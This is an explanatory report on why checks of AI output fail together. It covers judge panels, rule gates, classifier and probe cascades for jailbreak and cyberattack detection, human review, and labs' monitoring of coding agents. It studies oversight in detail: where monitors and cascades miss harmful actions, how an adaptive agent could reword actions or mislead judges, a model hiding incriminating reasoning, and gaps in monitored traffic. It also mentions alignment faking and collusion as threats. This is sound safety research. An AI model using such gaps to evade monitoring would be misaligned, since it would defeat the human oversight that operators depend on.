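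Even if the convergence is real, two better verifiers can still miss fewer errors together than two worse ones. Suppose two older verifiers each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. Then 15% of errors get past both older verifiers, and 3% get past both newer ones. But the second verifier catches 49% of the errors the first one misses in the older pair and 38% in the newer pair, so the second check adds less for the same computation.

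The evidence from 2026 is thin. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the panel fell to 1.93 effective votes by the Kish formula. The seven remaining judges would have been worth 2.09 with the original correlation, so the better judges' errors overlapped slightly more. Manrique and colleagues report that their strongest models gave similar answers regardless of who made them, but they didn't adjust for accuracy, and accurate models often agree because both are right. Two models that are right 90.5% and 86.9% of the time must agree on at least 77% of questions. No study published by December 2026 appears to have repeated the 2025 comparisons with 2026's leading models, or to have measured how often several of them accept the same wrong output.

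## How to make a second check fail differently

Kohli's nine judges shared so many errors that a vote among them did no better than the best one alone. A second check catches more errors if it fails for different reasons than the first. The two sites of the isoleucine enzyme work this way, since one rejects amino acids that are too large and the other rejects ones that are too small. Checks can share at least six things that lead them to the same mistakes.

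| What two checks share | Change that removes it | Evidence that the change helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Use a check that doesn't learn from data, such as fixed rules | Good on familiar cases, weak on unfamiliar ones |
| Model family | Use a model from another family | Helps, but leaves much of the overlap |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions or assign another role | Almost no effect from rewording alone |
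| Evidence | Let the second check run the code or look up the facts itself | Strong in principle, with few direct measurements |
| Specification | Have whoever wants the result review the requirement | Studies show the problem more clearly than the remedy |
| Sight of the other verdict | Record each verdict before revealing the other | Experiments with people, apparently none with AI judges |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a similar list for AI systems that write, defend and test software. Buying models from different companies removes only part of the overlap, because the companies train on much of the same public material. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% had vulnerabilities and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which two verifiers were trained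 on separate data to see whether their errors diverge.

Ghanem also proposes measuring the overlap between a generator and its verifier by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the generator's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A verifier that misses 30% of the generator's errors and 10% of the others has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The ratio can mislead if the errors from elsewhere are easier to notice, as planted errors often are.

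### Changing the prompt or the model

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these changes. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. The prompts gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. The team discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest.

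Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for votes among five. That was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share depended mostly on whether the five programs came from the same model:

| Feature | Share of possible gain if all five programs had it in common | Share if it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
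| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Groups from a single model still reached a higher final reliability (0.94) than mixed groups (0.91), probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests. A varied panel of weak models can therefore be worse than a uniform panel of strong ones.

Programs also failed together more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Nogueira and colleagues measured this overlap in standard deviations above what independence predicts. The average rose from 2.0 on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases, partly because there were about twice as many edge-case tests and the score grows with the number of tests. Expressed as a correlation, the overlap rose from roughly 0.68 to 0.77.

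Those programs were all attempts at the same task, whereas Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how a verifier's relation to the generator affects its usefulness. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured *verifier gain*, the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model from its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

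Training models to reason widened the difference in two generations of Qwen models, making them more lenient toward their own wrong answers but more useful for checking answers from other model families. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so when Qwen3 checks its own answer again, it may mostly repeat the first check.

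Some of the advantage of checking across model families may come from differences in strength. A gate with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a generator's accuracy from 50% to 75%, but from 90% to only 96.4%. A strong model has more errors to remove when it checks weaker families than when it checks itself, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker generators' errors are also easier to catch. The comparison therefore supports using a checker from another family, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the difference in family.

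An operator can also change several things at once. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of AI validators that approves or rejects changes to cloud computing systems. The validators must come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles have a veto. In tests on 500 scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3% with the panel, with a median delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds.

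He and Yu tested their own system and left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results. Going from one validator to the panel also changes the number of validators and the voting rule, so these two figures do not show how much of the improvement came from variety.

### The mistake that survived a vote

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a missile-defense program. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. They then ran each of those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

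At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Nearly all the remaining failures came from one mistake. The program had to decide whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

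The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, these shared failures account for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures. Voting reduces those 157 only to 131, but it reduces the other 230 to almost zero.

A gate that stops whenever the programs disagree would catch this mistake more often than a majority vote. The majority vote misses it when at least two of the three programs are faulty, which is the case in about 31% of the possible groups. The stricter gate would miss it only when all three are faulty, in about 5% of groups. However, the stricter gate would also stop when the majority is right and one program disagrees.

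Some failures came from the specification, which did not make clear how to compare an angle with a threshold. Two formulas that agree in exact arithmetic gave different answers under the required rounding rule. Writing more programs from the same specification cannot settle which reading is right. Ghanem argues that the people the system is for should decide, because no automatic check tests whether the stated requirement is right.

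### Pairing fixed rules with AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different kinds of gates miss the same harmful actions. The study used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, such as shell commands, each labeled with the correct verdict of allow, warn or block. Of these, 560 were labeled "block".

One gate was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns, with no AI involved. The other four were AI judges: GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. These two pairs show the main result:

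| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The last column is Yang's measure, *multiplication-equivalent layers*. It is the number of independent gates, each with the group's typical miss rate, that would produce the actual joint miss rate:

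equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two gates, the square root of their product). For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. The measure uses the joint miss rate directly, whereas the Kish formula uses the variance of an average.

Two gates that overlap completely can score above 1. If one misses 50% of harmful actions and the other misses 10%, all of which the first also misses, the joint miss rate is 10% and the score is 1.54. Yang therefore reports each result alongside the minimum score, which is the score complete overlap would give.

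Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to fewer than 1.8 layers. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions, and it overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

That last result does not necessarily conflict with the advantage Lu and colleagues found across families, because they varied how different a verifier was from the generator, while Yang varied how different two verifiers were from each other when judging the same outside material. Yang's Claude judges were also three different models, whose errors tend to overlap less than those of repeated runs of a single model.

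The individual miss rates depended heavily on the model version. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In a later run, Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 harmful actions but raised 76 false alarms. The provider also answered 50 of the 112 batches of Opus requests with an older version. When Yang repeated the study with fixed versions, the gap between rule pairs and judge pairs remained.

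Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and the judges, but there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate one, so the results do not prove that the two are independent. Why the judges overlap is also unclear, since Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficult cases, depending on the method.

### Why accuracy did not predict the benefit

Yang also measured what each gate would add to a panel of three judges. Four judges can form four such panels. For each panel, Yang counted the harmful actions that the gate caught and the panel missed, then added up the four counts. The same action can count more than once.

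| Added gate | Miss rate alone | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate, but the rules added about four times as many catches as the judge did. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but added no catches to the panels, because the judges already caught those actions. To measure how much a gate adds, an operator has to test the whole stack with and without it.

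These figures count a "review" verdict, which sends the action to a person, as a miss. GPT-5.5 gave that verdict on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and no other gate gave it more than 17 times. GPT-5.5 misses 9.8% of harmful actions by this count. If every review counted as a catch instead, it would miss 1.4% and look like the best judge by far.

Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether reviews counted as catches, and counting them favored GPT-5.5 each time. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges caught 21 more harmful actions when reviews counted and 13 more when they didn't.

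The right count depends on what happens after an action reaches a person. If reviewers stopped 80% of the 47 actions, GPT-5.5 and the reviewers together would miss about 3%. Yang had no data on reviewers, so the study reports both extremes.

### Unfamiliar cases and adaptive attackers

The rules did much worse outside the cases their developers knew. They missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two sets that the developers had used to tune or patch them, but 53% in a third set about cloud services and other unfamiliar areas. Even if the rules and a judge err independently on the third set, the rules let through about half of what the judge misses. That set had only 87 harmful actions, too few to show whether the rules shared fewer misses with the judges than the judges shared with one another.

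Yang then tried 558 risky shell scripts from another research team. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale from complete overlap to independence, the rules paired with a judge were only about halfway, although pairs of judges were much closer to complete overlap. The near-independence in the main result therefore may not hold for cases that are hard for every gate.

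None of these tests included an adversary that adapted to the gates. An agent that knew the rules could reword a harmful action until no pattern matched, leaving only the judge to stop it. It could also write text meant to mislead the judge. The comparison with the isoleucine enzyme fails here, because valine can't change its shape to get past the editing site.

### Checks that use outside evidence

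A judge that only reads an answer has to compare it with what the judge already knows. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on math and logic than on factual questions. A verifier can confirm that a finished Sudoku obeys the rules without being able to solve the puzzle. To confirm a fact from memory, though, it has to know the fact, so two models that learned the same false claim will both accept it.

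Retrieving a source can reveal such an error, since the source may contradict what both models learned. The benefit shrinks if the verifier reads only the passage that the generator selected. He and Yu's design gives validators a separate record of the computers' current state along with the evidence the agent collected. False data in the underlying measurements could still mislead every validator at once.

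The evidence a judge sees can matter a lot. In Yang's results, the DeepSeek judge's misses on the unfamiliar set fell from five to zero when it could also read a human-written description of each action. The descriptions often named the threat, so the test was closer to giving the judge the answer than to a realistic check. If all the judges on a panel relied on such descriptions, they would also share any mistakes in them.

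Running a program provides evidence about what it does, which may differ from what it appears to do. Ghanem warns that if the same model writes the program and its tests, the tests will reflect the same assumptions. Nogueira and colleagues avoided this by taking the expected results from human-written programs. A fuzzer, an automatic tool that feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, will not detect a program that leaks data without crashing.

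Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so the AI system that wrote the proof doesn't need to be reliable. The proof assistant could have a bug, but according to *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, it is far more likely that someone has proved the wrong statement.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that no payment will overdraw an account. An AI system writes the claim in Lean as "the balance minus the payment is at least zero" and declares both amounts to be natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. The claim is then true of every payment, including one of $5 from an account that holds $3. Lean will correctly accept the proof, and checking the proof again will not reveal the error in the claim.

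Someone has to compare the formal statement with what the bank meant, which is a different task from checking the proof. A second model may misread the statement in the same way as the first. One useful test is to try a case that ought to fail, such as the $5 payment.

Real software has had similar problems. *Automation and Validation* describes aircraft collision-avoidance software whose proof assumed that both objects flew at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises the same concern about proposals to prove AI systems safe, since any such guarantee depends on the chosen safety specification and model of the world.

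### Keeping verdicts separate

Two checks with different weaknesses can still fail together if one sees the other's verdict first. If two reviewers each independently miss 10% of errors, both will miss 1% of them. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, the second reviewer misses 55% of the errors the first one missed, and the joint miss rate rises to 5.5%.

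The evidence that seeing a first verdict influences a second judge comes from experiments on people. Ghanem cites one in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In another experiment, people relied less on an AI system's advice when they had to form their own judgment before seeing it. No published study appears to have measured how much AI judges' errors converge when they see one another's verdicts. Hiding the first verdict until the second judge has answered takes little effort, and the judges can still compare reasons afterward.

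### Whether alignment methods fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole methods for making AI systems safe. If the methods tend to fail under the same conditions, combining them adds little protection.

Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that could defeat a method:

- Developers are unwilling to accept its costs.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
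- Models learn early in training to fake good behavior.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehavior.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

They then judge which conditions threaten each of seven methods.

| Method | Basic idea | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
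| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Reward outputs that people prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Reward outputs that an AI judge prefers | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Have two AI systems argue before a judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
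| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Have a person split hard tasks among AI helpers, then train on the results | 2 |

The first three methods share five of the seven conditions and are the easiest to add to current training. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky. They suggest research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

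The argument points to a real weakness, but the table can't show how strongly the methods' failures are correlated. A mark means only that a method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two pairs of methods can have the same marks but different degrees of correlation. For example, suppose a shared condition holds 10% of the time, and two methods each fail 1% of the time without it. If each fails half the time when the condition holds, both fail together about seven times as often as independence predicts. If each fails only 5% of the time when it holds, they fail together less than twice as often as independence predicts.

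Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the marks in their table are doubtful. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could catch failures that training does not prevent. Their analysis is therefore compatible with the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that current techniques are all flawed but layering them can give much stronger protection.

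The multiplication argument also applies less well to training methods than to gates. Training methods used together change the same model, so one may strengthen or undo another's effect, whereas a gate passes the output unchanged to the next gate. A model trying to evade its safeguards could also look for situations in which several of them fail, so the rate at which they fail together under ordinary conditions might greatly understate the risk.

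## Where to spend checking effort, from cheap filters to human review

Running every check on every action gives the fewest misses, but when agents take a million actions a day, it requires too much computation and more reviewers than anyone can hire. Large monitoring systems therefore tend to be escalation cascades, with a low-compute filter first, a higher-compute check second and human review last. In the basic version, a harmful action reaches a person only if every earlier stage flags it.

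### A million actions, 100 of them harmful

In this invented example, the filter catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones. A check that uses more computation then catches 90% of the harmful actions it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful actions it examines | Harmless actions it examines | Harmful actions it flags | Harmless actions it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
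| Filter | 100 | 999,900 | 95 | 19,998 |
| Costlier check | 95 | 19,998 | 85.5 | 200 |

People read about 285 cases, of which about 85 are harmful. At 200 cases per person per day, this takes fewer than two people. Without the second check, they would have to read 20,093 cases, which would take about 100 people. If the second check takes 100 times as much computation as the filter, the cascade uses 3% of the computation needed to run the second check on every case.

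The savings come with more misses. The filter misses five harmful actions and the second check, which uses more computation, misses 9.5 more on average, so 14.5 never reach a person. An all-must-accept stack built from the same two checks would miss only 0.5 if their errors were independent. But it would block about 29,800 harmless actions, and the second check would have to examine about 980,000 actions.

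The arithmetic is the same as in molecular proofreading, with the rare harmful action in place of the right tRNA. Each stage discards most of the harmless actions around it. The odds that a case is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. The filter multiplies them by 47.5 and the more compute-intensive check by 90, which brings them to about 3 to 7. The ribosome also runs its fuel-free check first and uses GTP only on the tRNAs that pass. The comparison fails when a stage discards an item by mistake, because another right tRNA will soon arrive at the ribosome, but a harmful action that the filter clears has already happened.

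### Overlapping errors in a cascade

Suppose the more compute-intensive check would miss ten of the 100 harmful actions if it examined them all. The cascade then misses ten actions in total if the filter's five misses are all among those ten, and 15 if none of them are. Overlap lowers the total because an action that both checks would miss counts only once. By contrast, in the all-must-accept stack, complete overlap would raise the misses from 0.5 to five.

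False alarms work the other way. Suppose the second check would flag 1% of all harmless actions. If its false alarms are unrelated to the filter's, it also flags 1% of the harmless actions that the filter sends it. If the same harmless actions tend to set off both checks, it flags a much larger share of them.

| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms that reach people | Reviewers needed |
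|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,593 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | 4,379 | 22 |
| 0.7 (complete overlap) | 9,999 | 50 |

The filter and the second check will probably share some false alarms. Deleting a test database looks much like deleting a real one, for example, so both may flag it. To estimate the overlap in advance, an operator can measure the second check's false-alarm rate on actions the filter has flagged, since its rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower. Checks that disagree about harmful actions suit a stack but may work poorly in a cascade, which needs checks that disagree about harmless ones.

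### Guarding Claude

Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version, which refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations and increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs. They paid testers to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give information it should withhold. They counted a breach as serious if a single jailbreak method got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

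| Design | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of prompt and response | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the response together with the prompt | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

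In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and sends it about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the larger one on everything, and the filter accounts for 77% of that. Making the filter cheaper was the obvious next step. (Most of the saving over the single classifier had another source, since a newer model and better engineering alone cut its cost threefold.)

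A *probe* is a very small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it guards. The model has already computed that activity to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. Their probe escalated 5.5% of traffic. Total checking computation therefore falls from 43% to 5.5% of what running the larger classifier on everything would take, the eightfold saving they report.

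For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's and classifier's scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, so a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. This should miss fewer harmful cases than a rule that requires both to flag an exchange. Combining a probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, and the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. That is evidence about misses, but it doesn't show whether a probe and a classifier also raise different false alarms, which matters more for the size of a queue.

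The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in security. The 5.1 in the last row is based on a single breach in about 198,000 attempts. If the new system were no better than the previous generation, testers would still have found at most one breach about 12% of the time. The refusal rates come from real traffic, where the final system ran for a month without acting on its verdicts. These rates include any justified refusals, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%, or 500 in a million exchanges.

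### Guarding Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied how Google DeepMind could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because many legitimate security questions look like these requests. The researchers compared probes against Gemini models instructed to judge each request.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
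|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short, direct attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Range of miss rates across five sets of attacks | 2.4% to 42.5% | 6.1% to 20.7% |

Running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much computation as running the larger model. The cascade uses the probe differently from the million-action example. If the probe's score is very low, the system accepts the request, and if it is very high, the system treats the request as an attack. Only requests with scores in between go to the larger model. A harmful request can therefore be accepted without passing every stage, and a very low or very high score is final even when it is wrong.

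Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error score than the probe or Flash achieved alone, and a cascade could beat Flash alone with about a fiftieth of its computation. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking could change with more data. The score also depends on a choice to weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. A company that cared more about misses would set the thresholds to send more requests to the larger model.

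Later stages can't catch what a filter misses, so a filter's blind spots matter more than theirs. The simplest probe in the study averaged its signal over the whole prompt and missed 99% of attack requests in very long prompts, where the harmful part was heavily diluted. The selected probe uses the strongest signal from any short stretch of text and missed 3%. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. These figures come from their tests, not live traffic.

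### Choosing the next check

An operator with spare computation can rerun an existing check, add a different one, or send more cases to people. Aksu proves that the best way to use a fixed budget is to keep choosing whichever check adds most to the log odds per unit of budget, until all the checks in use would add the same amount per unit. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition.

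Suppose an AI judge takes one unit of effort per run and, as in Han's example of correlated gates, each repeat catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose also that a different kind of check takes five units, has a likelihood ratio of 20, and makes errors unrelated to the judge's.

| Option | Gain in log-odds | Cost | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run of the judge | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
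| Second run of the judge | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The different check | 3.00 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Third run of the judge | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |

The rule is to run the judge twice and then run the different check. This uses seven units and multiplies the odds by about 130, while seven runs of the judge use the same amount and multiply them by about 32. The rule depends on accurate estimates of correlation. An operator who assumed the judge's runs were independent would value each one at 1.20 and never run the different check.

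Aksu's rule sets how much checking to do but treats all cases alike. To decide which cases to hand over, Aksu uses Chow's rule, which is to act on a verdict only if the probability that it is right exceeds 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error). If a human review costs $5 and a missed harmful action does $50,000 of damage, the system should let an action through only when it is more than 99.99% likely to be harmless.

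Among the million actions, about one in 196,000 of those the filter clears is harmful, which is well within the limit. The filter flags roughly 19,800 others that the second check then clears, and one in 2,085 of these is harmful, which exceeds the limit. Under Chow's rule, people would review all 19,800, at a cost of about $99,000, to prevent up to $475,000 of damage. That would take 99 reviewers, more than most operators have. Operators with only a few spare hours for review would do much better to sample cases where the two checks disagreed than to sample traffic at random.

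Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities, and a model's stated confidence is often wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, get around this with a guarantee based on testing. Their judges compare two AI answers and pick the one a person would prefer. The method works as follows:

1. The user sets a target, such as 80% agreement with people.
2. The judge estimates its confidence by imitating several different human annotators and measuring how often they agree.
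3. On a sample of comparisons that people have already labeled, the method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and relaxes it step by step. It stops before the data can no longer support the target.
4. In use, the judge decides the cases above its threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model with a threshold of its own. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with the voters. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of cases, even though it included much smaller models such as Mistral-7B.

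The guarantee holds only on average over the cases the system decides, and only if new cases resemble the labeled sample, a condition an adversary can deliberately break. It also covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong themselves. As with any test of a very low error rate, a stricter target requires more labeled cases. These limits make the method better suited to the middle of a cascade than to the final check.

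### People as a layer

Human reviewers have miss and false-alarm rates like any other gate, and those rates change with working conditions. The best measurements come from medicine, especially breast screening, where researchers eventually learn which mammograms showed cancer. We don't know how well these numbers apply to people who read logs of AI actions, so they are more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

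People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Those six knew they were in a study, which may explain some of the improvement, but experiments with ordinary visual search show the same pattern.

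A cascade thus helps reviewers by raising the share of harmful cases in their queue, as well as by shortening it. In the million-action example, 30% of the queue is harmful. If the false alarms of the two checks overlap completely, the queue grows to about 10,000 cases and the harmful share falls below 1%, close to that in breast screening. If reviewers then missed 30% of harmful cases instead of 12%, the whole system would miss 40 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 25. Operators can raise the harmful share by adding known harmful cases to the queue, as airport security does with fake images of weapons. This takes up reviewers' time, but it also lets operators measure their miss rate.

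The evidence on workload is more mixed. British screening centers have two people read each mammogram, usually in the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested, in a trial of 1.2 million women, whether the second reader would catch more cancers by going through the batch in reverse, so that the two readers would not be tired at the same point. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% without it, and they showed no sign of finding fewer cancers as a batch went on. A stream of mostly useless alerts may do more harm than tiredness. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. That study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably differed in other ways.

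Seeing an AI's verdict can make human reviewers less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms next to a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was right, about 80% of the radiologists' own grades were right. When it was wrong, only 20% of inexperienced readers' grades and 46% of very experienced readers' grades were right. Reviewers in a cascade always know that the system flagged a case, because only flagged cases reach them. The system can still withhold its reasons until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, though this slows the review.

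The MASAI trial in Sweden had a more encouraging result. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that system or one in which a single radiologist read most mammograms and two read those an AI scored as riskiest. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, many of which are misses, were also less frequent in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, but that difference could be chance. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the riskier images, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from directing their effort and how much from the marks.

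The same approach makes sense for the queue of 285. If one reviewer misses 12% of the harmful cases, about ten remain among the roughly 210 cases that the reviewer clears. A second person who reads those 210 without knowing the first verdict would find up to nine, or one for every 23 cases read. Reading the cases that the more compute-intensive check cleared would find at most one for every 2,085. The second reader will find fewer than nine if some cases are hard for everyone, but the gap is so wide that this hardly affects the choice of which cases to read. Reviewers' miss rates also determine how much credit a monitor should get for sending a case to review, and several of Yang's conclusions depended on that choice.

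### What laboratories say about their own pipelines

AI companies now run cascades of this kind on their own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's system as of March 2026. A single model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agent's tool use and written reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Because this kind of review happens after the session, it can reveal a harmful action but can't prevent it.

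By October the company had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five:

- activation probes, which it calls layer 0
- a model-based reviewer
- an investigative agent
- automated investigation
- human response

OpenAI's stated aim is for people to intervene before an incident escalates. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

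Monitoring has also spread to customers' use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra states that the company monitors all external use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to the same document, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI bases its concern about evasion mainly on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra also behaved better in the company's other evaluations. Still, flags can fall because a model behaves better or because monitoring misses more, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. This matters more because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026)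 includes monitoring among the company's main ways of measuring whether its models behave as intended.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory's pipeline in general terms. An AI monitor reads coding agents' actions and reasoning, a further stage filters and summarizes the alerts, and a small team reviews a minority of the resulting cases. If the team in the million-action example had time for only 100 of its 285 cases and chose them at random, it would see about 30 of the 85 harmful ones. Reviewers who work from summaries also depend on what an AI system included. Alongside this pipeline, the laboratory runs classifiers that can block the most autonomous agents' actions and a separate monitor that works offline.

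These stages can check only the actions that the monitors receive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. It also reports that the evaluation group METR found larger gaps at Anthropic, where internal monitoring left out traffic from outside the company's Claude Code tool and missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. The paper describes similar limits in the monitors that developers use during training.

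In the million-action example, leaving 0.1% of actions unmonitored would miss only a tenth of a harmful action on average if harm were spread evenly. But harm may not be spread evenly, since the traffic that escapes monitoring is concentrated in custom and local setups, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. If 5% of harmful actions occurred in that unmonitored traffic, the gap would miss as many of them as the filter does.
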